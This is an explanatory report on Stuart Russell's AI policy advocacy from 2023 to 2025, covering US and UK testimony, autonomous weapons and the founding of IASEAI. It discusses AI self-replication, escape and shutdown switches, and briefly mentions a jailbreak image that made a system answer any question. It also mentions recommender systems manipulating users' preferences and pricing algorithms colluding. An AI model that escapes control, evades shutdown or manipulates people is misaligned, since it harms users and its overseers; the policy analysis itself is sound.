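# Stuart Russell's testimony, summit and UN advocacy on AI, 2023 to 2025

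## The US Senate testimony of July 2023

Stuart Russell is a professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, where he directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI. He and Peter Norvig wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the field's standard textbook. Since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, he has pressed legislatures and international bodies to make developers prove that advanced AI is safe before they build or sell it. His reasons come from a research question he calls the problem of control, which is how people can permanently keep power over machines more capable than themselves.

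Engineers usually build an AI system by giving it an objective and letting it find actions that achieve it. Russell worries that people state objectives badly. King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, got his wish, and could no longer eat. A machine with a wrong fixed objective fails in the same way, and a more capable machine fails worse because it can gather resources or prevent human interference. Russell (2023), in *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, offered social media as an early case. Companies trained recommender systems to maximise clicks, and the systems learned to get clicks by changing what users wanted. He based this claim on theory and simulation, and complained that the platforms would not give researchers the data for a large-scale test.

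Russell signed two public statements on AI in the spring of 2023. An open letter published by the Future of Life Institute in March asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. A one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety in May called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. No pause followed, but in September Russell told a House of Lords inquiry, the Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models* (2023), that the March letter had worked as a wake-up call for governments.

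### The hearing and the proposals

Russell appeared before the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law on 25 July 2023. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired it, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was the senior Republican. Four days earlier, seven AI companies had made voluntary safety commitments at the White House. In the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), Blumenthal calls those commitments "unspecific and unenforceable" and asks for help writing "real laws, enforceable laws". The other witnesses were Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, and Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, one of the scientists who developed deep learning. All three witnesses had signed the May statement and wanted regulation, so none of them argued against Russell's proposals.

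Russell treated licensing and registration as the prerequisite for everything else. A government would license the companies that provide AI and keep a register of hardware, software systems and possibly large training runs. Without a register, a regulator may not know that a system exists and so cannot withdraw it. Russell expected complaints about red tape and replied that a restaurant needs about ten permits to open, yet some 50,000 new ones open in the United States every year.

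Russell proposed that people have an absolute right to know whether they are dealing with a person or a machine. He told the senators that a reader can hardly ever identify a short machine-written text if its sender wants to hide its origin. The duty to disclose therefore has to fall on whoever runs the system.

He also wanted a ban on algorithms that can decide to kill. Most of these are a military matter outside the Judiciary Committee's field, but he could imagine armed security cameras on private doors. The simplest rule he proposed would forbid computer control of any physical device designed to inflict physical harm. He thought a general ban on autonomous weapons would be politically difficult, but saw a better chance of progress on nuclear launch decisions, in which both the United States and China had said AI should have no part.

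The termination obligation came from guidelines by the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group. A provider would have to build in a "demonstrably effective" means of shutting down its system, along with any copies or programs derived from it, and use it if it detected certain events. Russell named two such events, the system replicating itself and the system breaking into other computers. Copies are the hard part because a switch on the provider's own servers would not stop a copy running on someone else's. The provider would therefore have to show in advance either that its system cannot escape or that the switch would work wherever the system goes.

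The proposal Russell repeated most often was compulsory recall. The law would list unacceptable behaviours, and a company would have to withdraw any system that showed one immediately, and might also be fined. It could not return the system to the market until it demonstrated that the system would never do it again. His examples included self-replication, defaming real people and helping terrorists build biological weapons. Russell called such rules necessary but not sufficient, since a system could obey all of them and still be dangerous. He valued them chiefly because a recall could put a company out of business, and that threat would lead companies to pay for research into how their own systems work.

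Taken literally, the rule would have forced every chatbot off the market in July 2023, because no developer could have proved that its model would never invent a false accusation. In his testimony, Russell listed false accusations that ChatGPT had made against a law professor, an Australian mayor and a radio host.

Russell proposed a new federal agency to enforce all this. It would bring technical expertise into government and could write rules faster than Congress passes statutes. He noted that the European Union had needed to add a new section to its AI Act for large language models (LLMs), the text-predicting systems behind ChatGPT, because its drafters had not foreseen them. A single agency could also represent the United States abroad. He also wanted an international coordinating body, perhaps modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency or the UN's civil aviation organisation.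 He argued that agreement was possible because every state has an interest in keeping AI under human control, an idea he later pursued through the campaign for international red lines.

His last proposal dealt with people who ignore the law. He argued that governments cannot police the spread of software, but that only a few factories make advanced chips, and each costs tens of billions of dollars. He therefore proposed building the safeguard into the hardware. Computers now run any program that isn't marked as malicious, and Russell wanted them to run only programs they can establish are safe. At first, a chip might only look for the cryptographic signature of an authorised producer, as many browsers already do. Later, each program would come with a mathematical proof that it has a stated safety property, which the chip would check before running the code. Computer scientists call this proof-carrying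 code, and George Necula described it in 1997. Finding a proof can take enormous effort, but checking one is quick and mechanical, so the system would not depend on trusting the programmer or a licensing office. Russell admitted that the switch would be "a huge lift". It also requires somebody to write the safety property in a form that a chip can check, and nobody has done that for a property such as "gives no help to bioweapon makers".

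### The burden of proof

Most of these rules rest on one principle. Russell wrote that in nuclear power, aviation and pharmaceuticals, "the regulated object must demonstrably meet specified safety criteria" before anyone deploys or sells it, and the provider must show that it does. He would keep this requirement even if providers could not meet it.

Russell explained the nuclear comparison to the Lords. A company cannot build a plant unless it shows the regulator that its design will fail no more than once in 10 million years. As he recalled it for the senators, the standard started at one major core accident in 10,000 years, then tightened to one in a million years and later to one in 10 million. The equivalent for an LLM might be a guarantee that it will not replicate itself, which he doubted any developer could give. Developers would say that LLMs have no notion of truth and that preventing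 bad behaviour is too hard, but he told the subcommittee, "This is no excuse." He thought regulators should first decide what safety requires, because rules based on what developers can currently satisfy might be very weak.

A simple calculation, which is not Russell's, illustrates how demanding the nuclear figure is. Suppose failures occur at random, at a constant average rate of r per year. The chance of seeing none in n years is then e^(−rn). The highest rate compatible with n failure-free years at 95% confidence is found by setting this chance to 5%, which gives r = 2.996/n, or about 3/n. Ten years without a failure therefore show only that the rate is below about 0.3 a year. Lowering that bound to one in 10 million would take 30 million failure-free system-years, equivalent to a thousand identical machines running for 30,000 years without a failure.

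Thirty million copies of a popular AI product could log those years in twelve months, but only after release, and the rule requires proof beforehand. The formula also assumes that failures are independent, which Russell denied for software. He told the Communications and Digital Committee that when seagulls fly into a jet engine, other seagulls do not start copying them. But a trick that defeats a chatbot's safety training works on every copy of that chatbot, and anyone can pass it on. His group had found such tricks, including an invisibly altered picture of the Eiffel Tower that made a system answer any question.

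Nuclear engineers calculate the figure of one core accident in 10 million years. For example, suppose a dangerous fault occurs once in ten years and causes a core accident only if three independent safety systems all fail, and each system fails once in every hundred times it is needed. The accident rate is then 1/10 × 1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100, or one in 10 million years, and engineers can measure every number in the product. This method requires a design whose parts people understand. An LLM is a circuit with billions of adjusted parameters, and it has no such parts whose failure rates engineers could multiply. Russell therefore told the senators that he leaned toward "mathematical guarantees rather than just best-effort guarantees", and he wanted research on AI built from well-defined components, so that engineers could derive the behaviour of the whole from them.

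### Can anyone supply the guarantee?

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), which Russell and Bengio wrote with a large group of colleagues, describes what such a guarantee would contain. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or a reliable upper limit on the probability that it does not. In a talk titled *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark argued that a country that forbids the sale of drugs without quantitative safety bounds should also forbid artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human ability in every relevant dimension, without such bounds. In a demonstration he called a toy example, software recovered the algorithm that a neural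 network had learned for adding numbers, and a verification tool proved that the algorithm adds any numbers correctly.

This scheme depends entirely on the world model. If the model leaves out a route to harm, the system remains dangerous even though the proof is valid. This was Andrew Dickson's central objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He argued that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules, and that even with such rules nobody could collect accurate enough data about the state of the world for a prover to work from. He expected no strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds said more bluntly that one proposal would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

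Steve Omohundro, who has long argued for provable safety, replied beneath *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He accepted most of Dickson's specific points but rejected the conclusion. He expected attackers to become more powerful and AI systems far more mathematically sophisticated, so he thought the slow uptake of formal methods didn't predict much about the next decade. Better theorem provers find proofs faster, so this seems a good answer to concerns about the effort that proofs require. It seems weaker on biology, because a prover still needs an accurate description of a cell to prove anything about it.

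Other critics hold that safe AI is impossible in principle. A paper by Alfonseca and colleagues argued from the theory of computation that no one can guarantee that a sufficiently complex AI will never act unsafely. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), objected to press accounts that read the result as ruling out safe design. Russell's scheme in any case doesn't require a procedure that can judge every possible program, because developers would have to supply proofs with their programs, and the regulator or the chip would reject any program without one. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, also derive an incompatibility, but they define a safe system as one that never makes a false claim, which is stricter than even the nuclear standard, which tolerates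 a failure every 10 million years.

### Amodei, Bengio and the senators' questions

Amodei asked that new models be required to pass "a rigorous battery of safety tests" before release, some of them run by third parties and by the government's national security experts. He also wanted a secure chip supply chain and funding for NIST, the federal standards institute, to improve the science of measurement. He considered the matter urgent because he saw a substantial risk that within two or three years AI could fill in the missing steps in making a biological weapon. He conceded that some systems would pass the tests and then turn out to be unsafe, so he also supported recalls. By the arithmetic above, testing of this kind can find dangers but cannot show that they are as rare as a nuclear regulator demands. Its advantage is that a government could have started testing in 2023, when no developer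 had a proof to submit.

Amodei did not mind whether a new agency or the existing ones ran the tests. Bengio, like Russell, wanted a single new agency, with licences and independent audits. He also wanted the world to spend as much on safety as on making AI more capable. He estimated that good regulation could cut the probability of a rogue AI "by maybe a factor of 100", but did not show the calculation. Much of the remaining risk would come from people who break the rules. Russell proposed using chips to deal with them, while Bengio proposed defensive research in several secure non-profit laboratories under multilateral oversight.

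When Blumenthal asked each witness about the 2024 election, Russell said he feared disinformation tailored to individuals. An operator could give a system everything a person had ever published, ask for a campaign aimed at that person, and repeat this "for a million people before lunch". He suggested that AI companies keep every output in an encrypted store, so that a platform could check an uploaded text against it without seeing private material. This would not catch text from models whose operators kept no store, and Bengio had just warned that some users of openly released models would not obey a labelling law. When Senator Amy Klobuchar complained that viewers overlook small labels, Russell proposed a big red frame around machine-generated images. He said he did not want a "Ministry of Truth", and pointed to courts, which have standards for finding out what is true rather than decreeing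 it.

Drawing on his experience as a state attorney general, Blumenthal said that consumers often ignored recalls, so an AI recall would need "teeth". A company can switch off a chatbot it hosts more easily than it can retrieve a car, but Amodei explained that developers can neither monitor nor withdraw downloadable models. Russell's answer for those models was liability. He argued that a company that sold enriched uranium in supermarkets would bear some of the blame if a customer built a bomb, whatever warning it printed on the packet. He added that recall depends on incident reports, and all three witnesses agreed that companies should have to file them.

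Russell had little hope that regulators could match the industry's resources. He told the Senate Judiciary Committee that about $10 billion a month was going into AGI start-ups, roughly ten times the budget of the National Science Foundation. His written figure was lower, at $20 billion for the first three months of 2023. Recall mattered to him partly because it could lead companies to spend their own money on safety. When Senator Marsha Blackburn asked whether the industry was mature enough to regulate itself, he said no.

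### US law by December 2026

Blumenthal and Hawley published a framework for a US AI Act on 8 September 2023, and Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* reported that Blumenthal hoped for a detailed proposal by the end of that year. CSET, a Georgetown University policy centre, lists five pillars, the first of which is a licensing regime under an independent oversight body. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Oversight of AI* explains that this body could audit companies seeking licences, and that citizens could sue over harms. Licensing and a new oversight body were close to Russell's ideas, but Blumenthal had named both in his opening remarks at the July hearing, before Russell spoke. The pillars do not include compulsory recall. Congress did not enact the framework, and AGORA's database entry *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* still lists it as a proposal.

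Senators Hawley and Blumenthal came closer to the burden of proof Russell wanted when they introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* on 29 September 2025. The bill would have the Department of Energy test advanced models. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reported that no developer could deploy a model until it met the safety criteria. Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* lists a penalty of at least $1 million a day and, as of June 2026, shows no action since the bill went to committee. Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026) reported that the two senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote a year after introducing the bill.

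Rival drafts had appeared by then. One from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In the Senate, Klobuchar was negotiating with the Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz over whether to impose a duty of care on developers and let the government block unsafe models, with companies able to challenge those decisions in court. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, noted that the negotiators had not published any text. President Trump still opposed regulation, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, judged that there was almost no chance left of action before the November midterms.

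Three states had meanwhile passed their own laws, which the trade publication The Paypers summarised in *New York RAISE Act* in November 2026. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires published frameworks, and it requires incident reports within 72 hours. Illinois has a similar law that will also require annual independent audits from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, published by the law firm Morrison Foerster in July 2026. None of the three laws requires developers to prove a model safe before release. No evidence ties the laws to Russell's testimony. Their clearest overlap with the hearing is incident reporting, which Blumenthal raised and every witness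 endorsed.

At the start of December 2026, Congress had still not created a federal AI regulator. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) count three serious proposals for one. All three would place the regulator in the Commerce Department, give it power to block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before any advanced model is released. Hashim and colleagues say this would write the Trump administration's current approach into law, and they report that the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

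## Evidence to the British and European Parliaments

On 15 June 2023, almost six weeks before the Senate hearing, Russell was the only witness at a session of the House of Lords Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee (2023). The subject was autonomous weapons, which most governments understand as weapons that can find, choose and attack people without human intervention. Russell had taken part in international discussions of these weapons since about 2014. He told the peers that he had no general objection to defence research, and that it was hardly moral to pay soldiers to die defending you and then refuse to help protect them.

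### A promise that excluded almost nothing

British ministers had said since 2013 that they did not intend to develop weapons that operate without human intervention. British diplomats repeated this in 2021 at talks in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. But Britain opposed a treaty against such weapons, and Russell asked why a country would refuse to ban something it had promised never to use. He said that if autonomous weapons could decide a war, this policy was "military suicide", because Britain would go without them while insisting that its enemies could have them.

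Russell thought the explanation lay in the word "autonomous". As he understood it, British policy reserved the word for machines "capable of accepting higher-level intent" and called any weapon that follows identifiable rules "automated". A drone that circles an area and fires at every heat source the size of a person follows rules, so Britain could build one and still keep its promise. Russell said the British definition described "the empty set". It also made a treaty harder to draft, because negotiators can start from a broad definition and narrow the ban by adding conditions, but they can do nothing with a category that has no members.

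Others made the same complaint. An earlier Lords committee on AI had warned of "an ill-considered drift into increasingly autonomous weaponry", according to *Lords AI committee*, by the campaign group Article 36. Christian Enemark, a professor who gave evidence after Russell, called Britain "a bit of an international outlier", according to a transcript published by UK Parliament.

The committee was surprised to find that Britain had no operational definition of autonomous weapons, according to its summary, UK Parliament's *Aspiration vs reality* (2023). The Ministry of Defence had argued that a narrow definition could quickly go out of date. Russell therefore seems to have been wrong about the current wording, but the practical effect was much as he described. Lord Clement-Jones, a member of the committee, said in the House of Lords' *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report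 Debate* (2024) that the missing definition allowed the government to say it neither had nor planned fully autonomous systems.

### Cheap weapons and the ban on platforms

Russell's main argument against these weapons was that one person could launch as many as they could afford, because autonomous drones do not need pilots. With remotely piloted drones, an attacker with a hundred pilots can fly only about a hundred. Russell imagined small quadcopters carrying grenades, launched by the tens of thousands or even millions. They could kill as many people as a hydrogen bomb without leaving a radioactive wasteland, and their owner could select victims by ethnicity, gender or age.

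Russell expected armed drones to spread as small arms have, and noted that about 100 million AK-47 rifles are in non-government hands. He guessed that such a drone might eventually cost as little as a landmine, about £6. That looks too low for a device with motors, a camera and a computer, but his argument doesn't depend on a price that low. At £500 each, ten thousand drones would cost £5 million, which many armed groups could afford.

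Russell used the phrase "sole ownership fallacy" for the assumption that only one's own side will have autonomous weapons. He said people make this mistake when they argue that such weapons keep our soldiers out of harm's way, because the other side's weapons would endanger those soldiers. He compared the situation to the American biological weapons programme of the 1960s, when biologists warned President Johnson that success would produce cheap weapons of mass destruction that others would probably use against the United States. Russell limited this argument to anti-personnel weapons. An autonomous submarine would encounter few civilians underwater, though it raises other problems, such as accidental escalation.

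Lord Browne, a former defence secretary, asked about weapons spreading beyond states. Russell conceded that nobody could stop the software from spreading, since much of it was already public. He said a self-driving car needs "eight 9s of reliability", or 99.999999%, while a weapon might need only one nine, or 90%. He therefore proposed banning the physical weapon rather than the software. A group like Islamic State could still convert civilian drones in a workshop, but at that scale it would gain little from autonomy, since human pilots were more effective. Making millions of weapons would require a factory, which inspectors could find. He suggested controls on civilian components like those the Chemical Weapons Convention places on precursor chemicals.

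The chairman, Lord Lisvane, pointed out that an inspector can count drones, but autonomy may consist of a few lines of code that a manufacturer could install as soon as the inspector leaves. Russell answered that a treaty should also regulate the design of piloted weapons. It could require an air gap, a physical separation between the drone's onboard computer and the circuit that fires the weapon, so that no software update could turn a piloted drone into an autonomous one. Inspectors could also check that a factory's output of piloted drones roughly matched the number of piloting stations.

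This is a good answer to secret reprogramming. A workshop could still rewire drones by hand, but rewiring a million of them would be a large industrial job and hard to hide. The claim that small groups gain nothing from autonomy is weaker. A piloted drone usually depends on a radio link, which an enemy can jam, so even a group with twenty drones might want some that can finish an attack alone. Russell's ban, which was meant to prevent mass production, would do little about those.

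### What the committee accepted and the government refused

The committee published its report, *Proceed with Caution*, on 1 December 2023. It asked the government to define a fully autonomous weapon as one that, once switched on, can find, choose and attack targets with lethal force without further action by its operator. This is close to the definition Russell had recommended. The committee also warned ministers against the "sole-ownership fallacy", his phrase, and asked for measures to limit the spread of the weapons' precursors.

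The committee did not adopt Russell's proposed ban on anti-personnel weapons. It wanted a swift international agreement, which could be a binding treaty or non-binding measures, according to UK Parliament's *Government warned to proceed with caution in development and use of AI*. The agreement would prohibit systems that cannot comply with international humanitarian law, the law governing conduct in war. Russell had already objected that the law bans such weapons anyway, so a prohibition on those terms adds clarity and perhaps enforcement but does not ban any new category of weapon.

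The UK Government's *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* (2024) rejected the definition. Ministers feared campaigners would use any official definition as the starting point for a treaty, which they called a threat to British defence interests at a time of Russian aggression in Ukraine. They expected adversaries to use legal instruments to hold back British research while pursuing unsafe weapons themselves. They responded to the sole-ownership fallacy by saying that work on countermeasures was under way. On attacks by non-state groups, they pointed to a Home Office unit that deals with drones.

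Russell asked why Britain would oppose a ban on weapons it had renounced. It did so because the government did not trust other countries to keep the ban and wanted room to build defences. Russell's proposal would make mass production easier to detect, but it could not force a major power to stop.

Russell and the government also disagreed about whether to regulate what a weapon does or what it could do. The government objected that a definition might cover systems merely because they could act autonomously, even if operators prevent them from doing so, and called this "an unacceptable constraint". Russell wanted to regulate that potential because software can make such a system autonomous overnight. If he is right about how easily an owner can reprogram a drone, rules about how operators use it will not help an inspector much.

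The government also argued that humanitarian law already covers any new weapon. That law requires attackers to distinguish combatants from civilians, to use force only where military necessity justifies it, and to keep civilian harm in proportion to the military advantage. Russell doubted that anyone could test whether a machine met all these requirements. Engineers can measure how well a program recognises objects, but researchers had already made a program classify a plastic turtle as a rifle by adding faint markings to it. An army that obtained its enemy's recognition code could print patterns on its tanks so that they registered as ostriches, or mark lampposts so that they registered as tanks. Proportionality is even harder to test because it depends on the wider military situation, and Russell did not know how to build a representative laboratory test for it.

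Russell thought the law was restraining Western armies. A commander who bombs a wedding by mistake may have acted in good faith, but one who launches a weapon knowing it cannot tell a wedding from a military gathering has deliberately used an indiscriminate weapon. Russell believed autonomous weapons had arrived so slowly partly because of this legal risk and partly because the best AI researchers refused to work on them.

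When peers debated the report in April 2024, Computer Weekly reported that some wanted the government to show more restraint and others wanted less, so that Britain could get ahead of its adversaries. Labour replaced the Conservatives in government that July, but British policy does not appear to have changed much. When an MP asked in October 2026 how Britain was working to regulate military AI, the minister's answer, in UK Parliament's *Armed Conflict* (2026), listed UN discussions, work with NATO and "practical risk-reduction measures", but did not mention a treaty or a definition.

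The Geneva talks also moved slowly. According to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the expert group adopted a report on its three years of sessions on 4 September 2026. Seven countries then proposed negotiating binding rules. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that in November the parties agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement in 2026. The convention works by consensus, so a single country can block such an agreement. Activists blamed Russia and the United States for weakening the text.

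### How dangerous are language models?

Russell returned to the Lords on 19 September 2023 for the Communications and Digital Committee's inquiry into LLMs. He sat on a panel with Phil Blunsom, an Oxford professor and chief scientist of Cohere, which builds and sells these models. Blunsom did not see a strong existential risk from LLMs, and certainly not one that called for a national response on the scale of those to nuclear proliferation or climate change. He worried more about national security, crime, fake audio, and people relying on the models for medical or legal decisions.

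Russell said he "would not completely disagree" about LLMs as they then existed. He did not think they were on the direct path to superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability. He called them "a piece of the puzzle" and said researchers were still working out its shape and where it fitted. Once they knew, he said, they would have taken a very big step towards superintelligent systems. The two professors disagreed less about the models of 2023 than about how reassuring their limits were.

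Russell thought the biggest thing AI still lacked was long-term planning in the real world. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at the board game Go, can look 60 to 80 moves ahead. A robot may have to send its motors a command every thousandth of a second, so looking 70 commands ahead covers only 0.07 seconds. People cope by planning at several levels of abstraction. Someone attending a committee meeting at the House of Lords first decides to go, then chooses a route, and leaves smaller decisions, such as which foot to move, until they come up.

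At Russell's rate, a one-hour journey takes 3.6 million motor commands, and no search could compare whole plans of that length. If the robot instead divides the journey into ten stages, each stage into ten smaller ones, and so on, it never has to consider a plan more than ten steps long. Seven levels are enough to reach individual commands, since they allow for 10 million of them. The hard part is finding useful stages, and Russell said researchers did not really know how to make a machine do that. He thought this ability would make AI far more useful and also far more dangerous, because a system would need it to overcome human resistance.

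Russell said some distinguished colleagues thought the world might have as little as five years to work out what to do. He was "a little more conservative", but could not say with any certainty that it would take more than 20 years.

He also described dangers that require no superintelligence. Simple learning algorithms that set prices in a competitive market can learn to keep them far above cost without communicating with each other. He suggested that systems that talk to hundreds of millions of people might similarly make Western countries and China gradually more hostile to each other, until they fought a nuclear war without knowing why. The pricing result comes from experiments, but the war scenario is speculation. Lord Griffiths told him, "It frightened the life out of me."

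In its February 2024 report, *Large language models and generative AI*, the committee considered fears of existential risk exaggerated and thought it almost certain that no such risk would materialise within three years. This was much closer to Blunsom's position than to Russell's. But the committee also wanted mandatory safety tests for high-risk models, which partly met Russell's demand that developers carry the burden of proof.

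### Russell's technical claims in 2026

AI models have become much better at planning since that session. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), the evaluation group METR reported how long a task models can complete half the time, measured by the hours a skilled human would need. The figure was about one hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new and harder tasks, most of them in software. Tasks that long require breaking the work into parts, keeping track of them and changing course when something fails.

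AI has also produced original mathematics. In *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described a proof by OpenAI's AI of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem about how closely computers can approximate solutions to hard optimisation problems. The proof comes with a version that a computer can check. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof's construction is completely new. A long proof also has levels, since a mathematician picks intermediate results first and fills in the details later.

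Russell's doubt that scaling alone would be enough has not been tested directly. Developers made LLMs bigger, but they also trained them by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, let them reason at length before replying, and gave them tools. Nobody simply trained a much larger next-word predictor and stopped there. His remark about the direct path has held up less well. Developers added the new methods to language models without having to replace the models, which makes LLMs look like a much larger piece of the puzzle than he suggested.

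His robot example also remains partly unresolved, because METR's tasks skip the lowest levels of Russell's hierarchy. A software agent can issue an instruction such as "run the tests" without planning actions millisecond by millisecond. His colleagues' five years run until September 2028. Blunsom's reassurance is also dated, because he was speaking of models that could not carry out long plans, and Russell had named that inability as one of the things that kept them safe.

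### The definition of AI in European law

Russell told the same committee that another definition worried him. He had spent many days that year in meetings at the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, where national delegations were arguing over one sentence defining AI. The European Union intended to use that sentence in its AI Act. The existing version required an AI system to have human-defined objectives, and Russell said this excluded ChatGPT. Nobody writes down the goals that a model picks up from imitating human text, so the wording at least left room for a developer to argue that the law did not apply. A lawyer could have replied that predicting the next word is an objective that humans chose.

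Several countries also wanted to count a system as AI only if it kept learning after release. Russell estimated that this would exclude about 99% of all AI systems, because developers normally switch learning off before deployment. Microsoft had left it on in its chatbot Tay, with disastrous results. He concluded that the delegations lacked technical expertise and wanted governments to employ experts as everyday advisers instead of just inviting them to hearings.

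The OECD changed its definition in November 2023. The new text allows for "explicit or implicit objectives", adds "content" to the list of things an AI system can produce, and treats learning after deployment as a feature that only some systems have. This removed both problems Russell had described, although the delegations negotiated the wording together and his influence is hard to isolate. The European Parliament approved the AI Act in March 2024 with a nearly identical definition.

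The European Commission set up an AI Office in January 2024, and the Act makes it partly responsible for enforcement. Russell had praised the plan for the office to the Lords, as a source of expertise and a single voice abroad. The Act also requires providers to make sure people know when they are talking to a machine. Russell had put this measure first on his list for the British government, though the Commission had already included it in its 2021 draft. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must evaluate them and reduce serious risks. Russell wanted developers to have to prove that a model is safe before releasing it, but the Act does not require this.

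## The founding of IASEAI and the Paris conference of February 2025

In September 2023 Russell complained that the technology industry had held off regulation for so long that officials were now "running around like headless chickens" (Taylor, 2023, *Spies, scientists, defense officials, and tech founders can't agree*). Britain was then preparing the first of a series of government summits on AI. Within eighteen months Russell had helped to found IASEAI, which wanted more from those summits than they delivered.

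### Bletchley and Seoul

The AI Safety Summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration accepting that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. They also commissioned a scientific report on AI risks. Bengio led the report, and Russell served as a senior adviser. In a paper published a week before the summit, Russell, Bengio and other researchers asked companies and governments to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use, and called for companies to be legally liable for harms they could have foreseen and prevented, according to PYMNTS's *Top AI Researchers Demand One Third of Funding for AI Safety Regulation*.

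Britain and South Korea held the second summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen AI companies promised to publish thresholds for unacceptable risk, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below them. This resembles the burden of proof Russell proposed, except that each company sets its own threshold, judges its own evidence and faces no penalty for breaking the promise.

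### A new association

Russell chaired a steering committee that formed in the same month, and in November 2024 it became a registered non-profit, the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI). CDAC Network, a humanitarian organisation affiliated with IASEAI, says that progress towards cooperation between governments had stalled after Bletchley, and that the committee wanted to create a global voice for civil society. Governments were still meeting and signing agreements, so the complaint was probably about enforcement. IASEAI wants binding rules in place of industry self-regulation, and it supports research on AI that developers can prove safe.

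Russell is IASEAI's president, and Mark Nitzberg, a colleague from his Berkeley centre, is interim executive director. Stellar Moments' *Stuart Russell on Why AI Safety Needs a Voice Beyond Big Tech* (2026), a summary of a webinar IASEAI held in January 2026, describes a volunteer organisation that accepts no corporate gifts. At least some of its money comes from the Future of Life Institute, which published the March 2023 pause letter. Two Future of Life Institute pages, both titled *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)* (2025 and 2026), list general grants of $1.85 million, announced in February 2025, and $1.95 million, announced in July 2026. IASEAI is therefore independent of AI companies but has relied on a funder with strong views about them.

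Individuals and organisations can both join IASEAI. It has more than 2,000 members, according to CDAC Network, and 136 affiliated organisations, according to the webinar summary. Although IASEAI refuses corporate money, one committee of its council includes Francesca Rossi of IBM, and Sasha Luccioni and Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face.

Luccioni studies AI's environmental impact and Mitchell its ethics. Their presence matters because researchers on AI's present harms have often been at odds with researchers on loss of control. Many in the first group thought that talk of extinction drew attention away from people AI was already hurting. IASEAI's priorities for 2026 cover both groups' concerns. They include a right to know whether one is dealing with a machine, privacy for conversations with AI, and rules against systems that make children emotionally dependent, as well as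 bans on self-replication and on advice about biological weapons.

These demands are compatible because Russell's burden of proof can apply to many of them. People who worry about impersonation and people who worry about escape can support the same law without agreeing on which danger is worse. But they would still have to argue over which behaviour a regulator with a small staff should examine first.

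IASEAI is also considering a binding principle for its members on lethal autonomous weapons, modelled on the American Medical Association's rule that doctors take no part in executions. Russell had told the Lords that the best AI researchers refused to work on such weapons. The principle would make refusal a professional duty, but only for those who choose to join IASEAI.

### The first conference

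IASEAI held its first conference at the OECD's headquarters in Paris on 6 and 7 February 2025. Russell already had ties to the OECD. Its *Expert Group on AI Futures Meeting 1 Summary* (2023) lists him, Rossi and a German official as the group's three chairs. Attendance was free but by invitation, and people applied with a statement of interest or an abstract, according to Civic Tech Field Guide's *Conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)*. Anyone could watch the livestream.

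According to ICT4Peace, the programme included sessions on safety engineering, manipulation, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and global coordination. Geoffrey Hinton, who had won the Nobel Prize in physics a few months earlier, spoke about what it means for a machine to understand something. Anca Dragan, head of AI safety at Google DeepMind, discussed the path to AGI.

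Bengio and Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, argued that the world should build "tool AI", constrained systems for particular purposes, and leave AGI alone. According to Knott's slides, *What happened at the Paris AI Summit*, Tegmark reasoned that people want AI for healthcare and do not need AGI to get it. He wanted inspections before release, like those for new drugs. Mitchell, from the other camp, reached a similar conclusion. "Fully autonomous AI agents should not be developed," she said, according to SCTY's attendee notes, *AI at a Crossroads* (2025).

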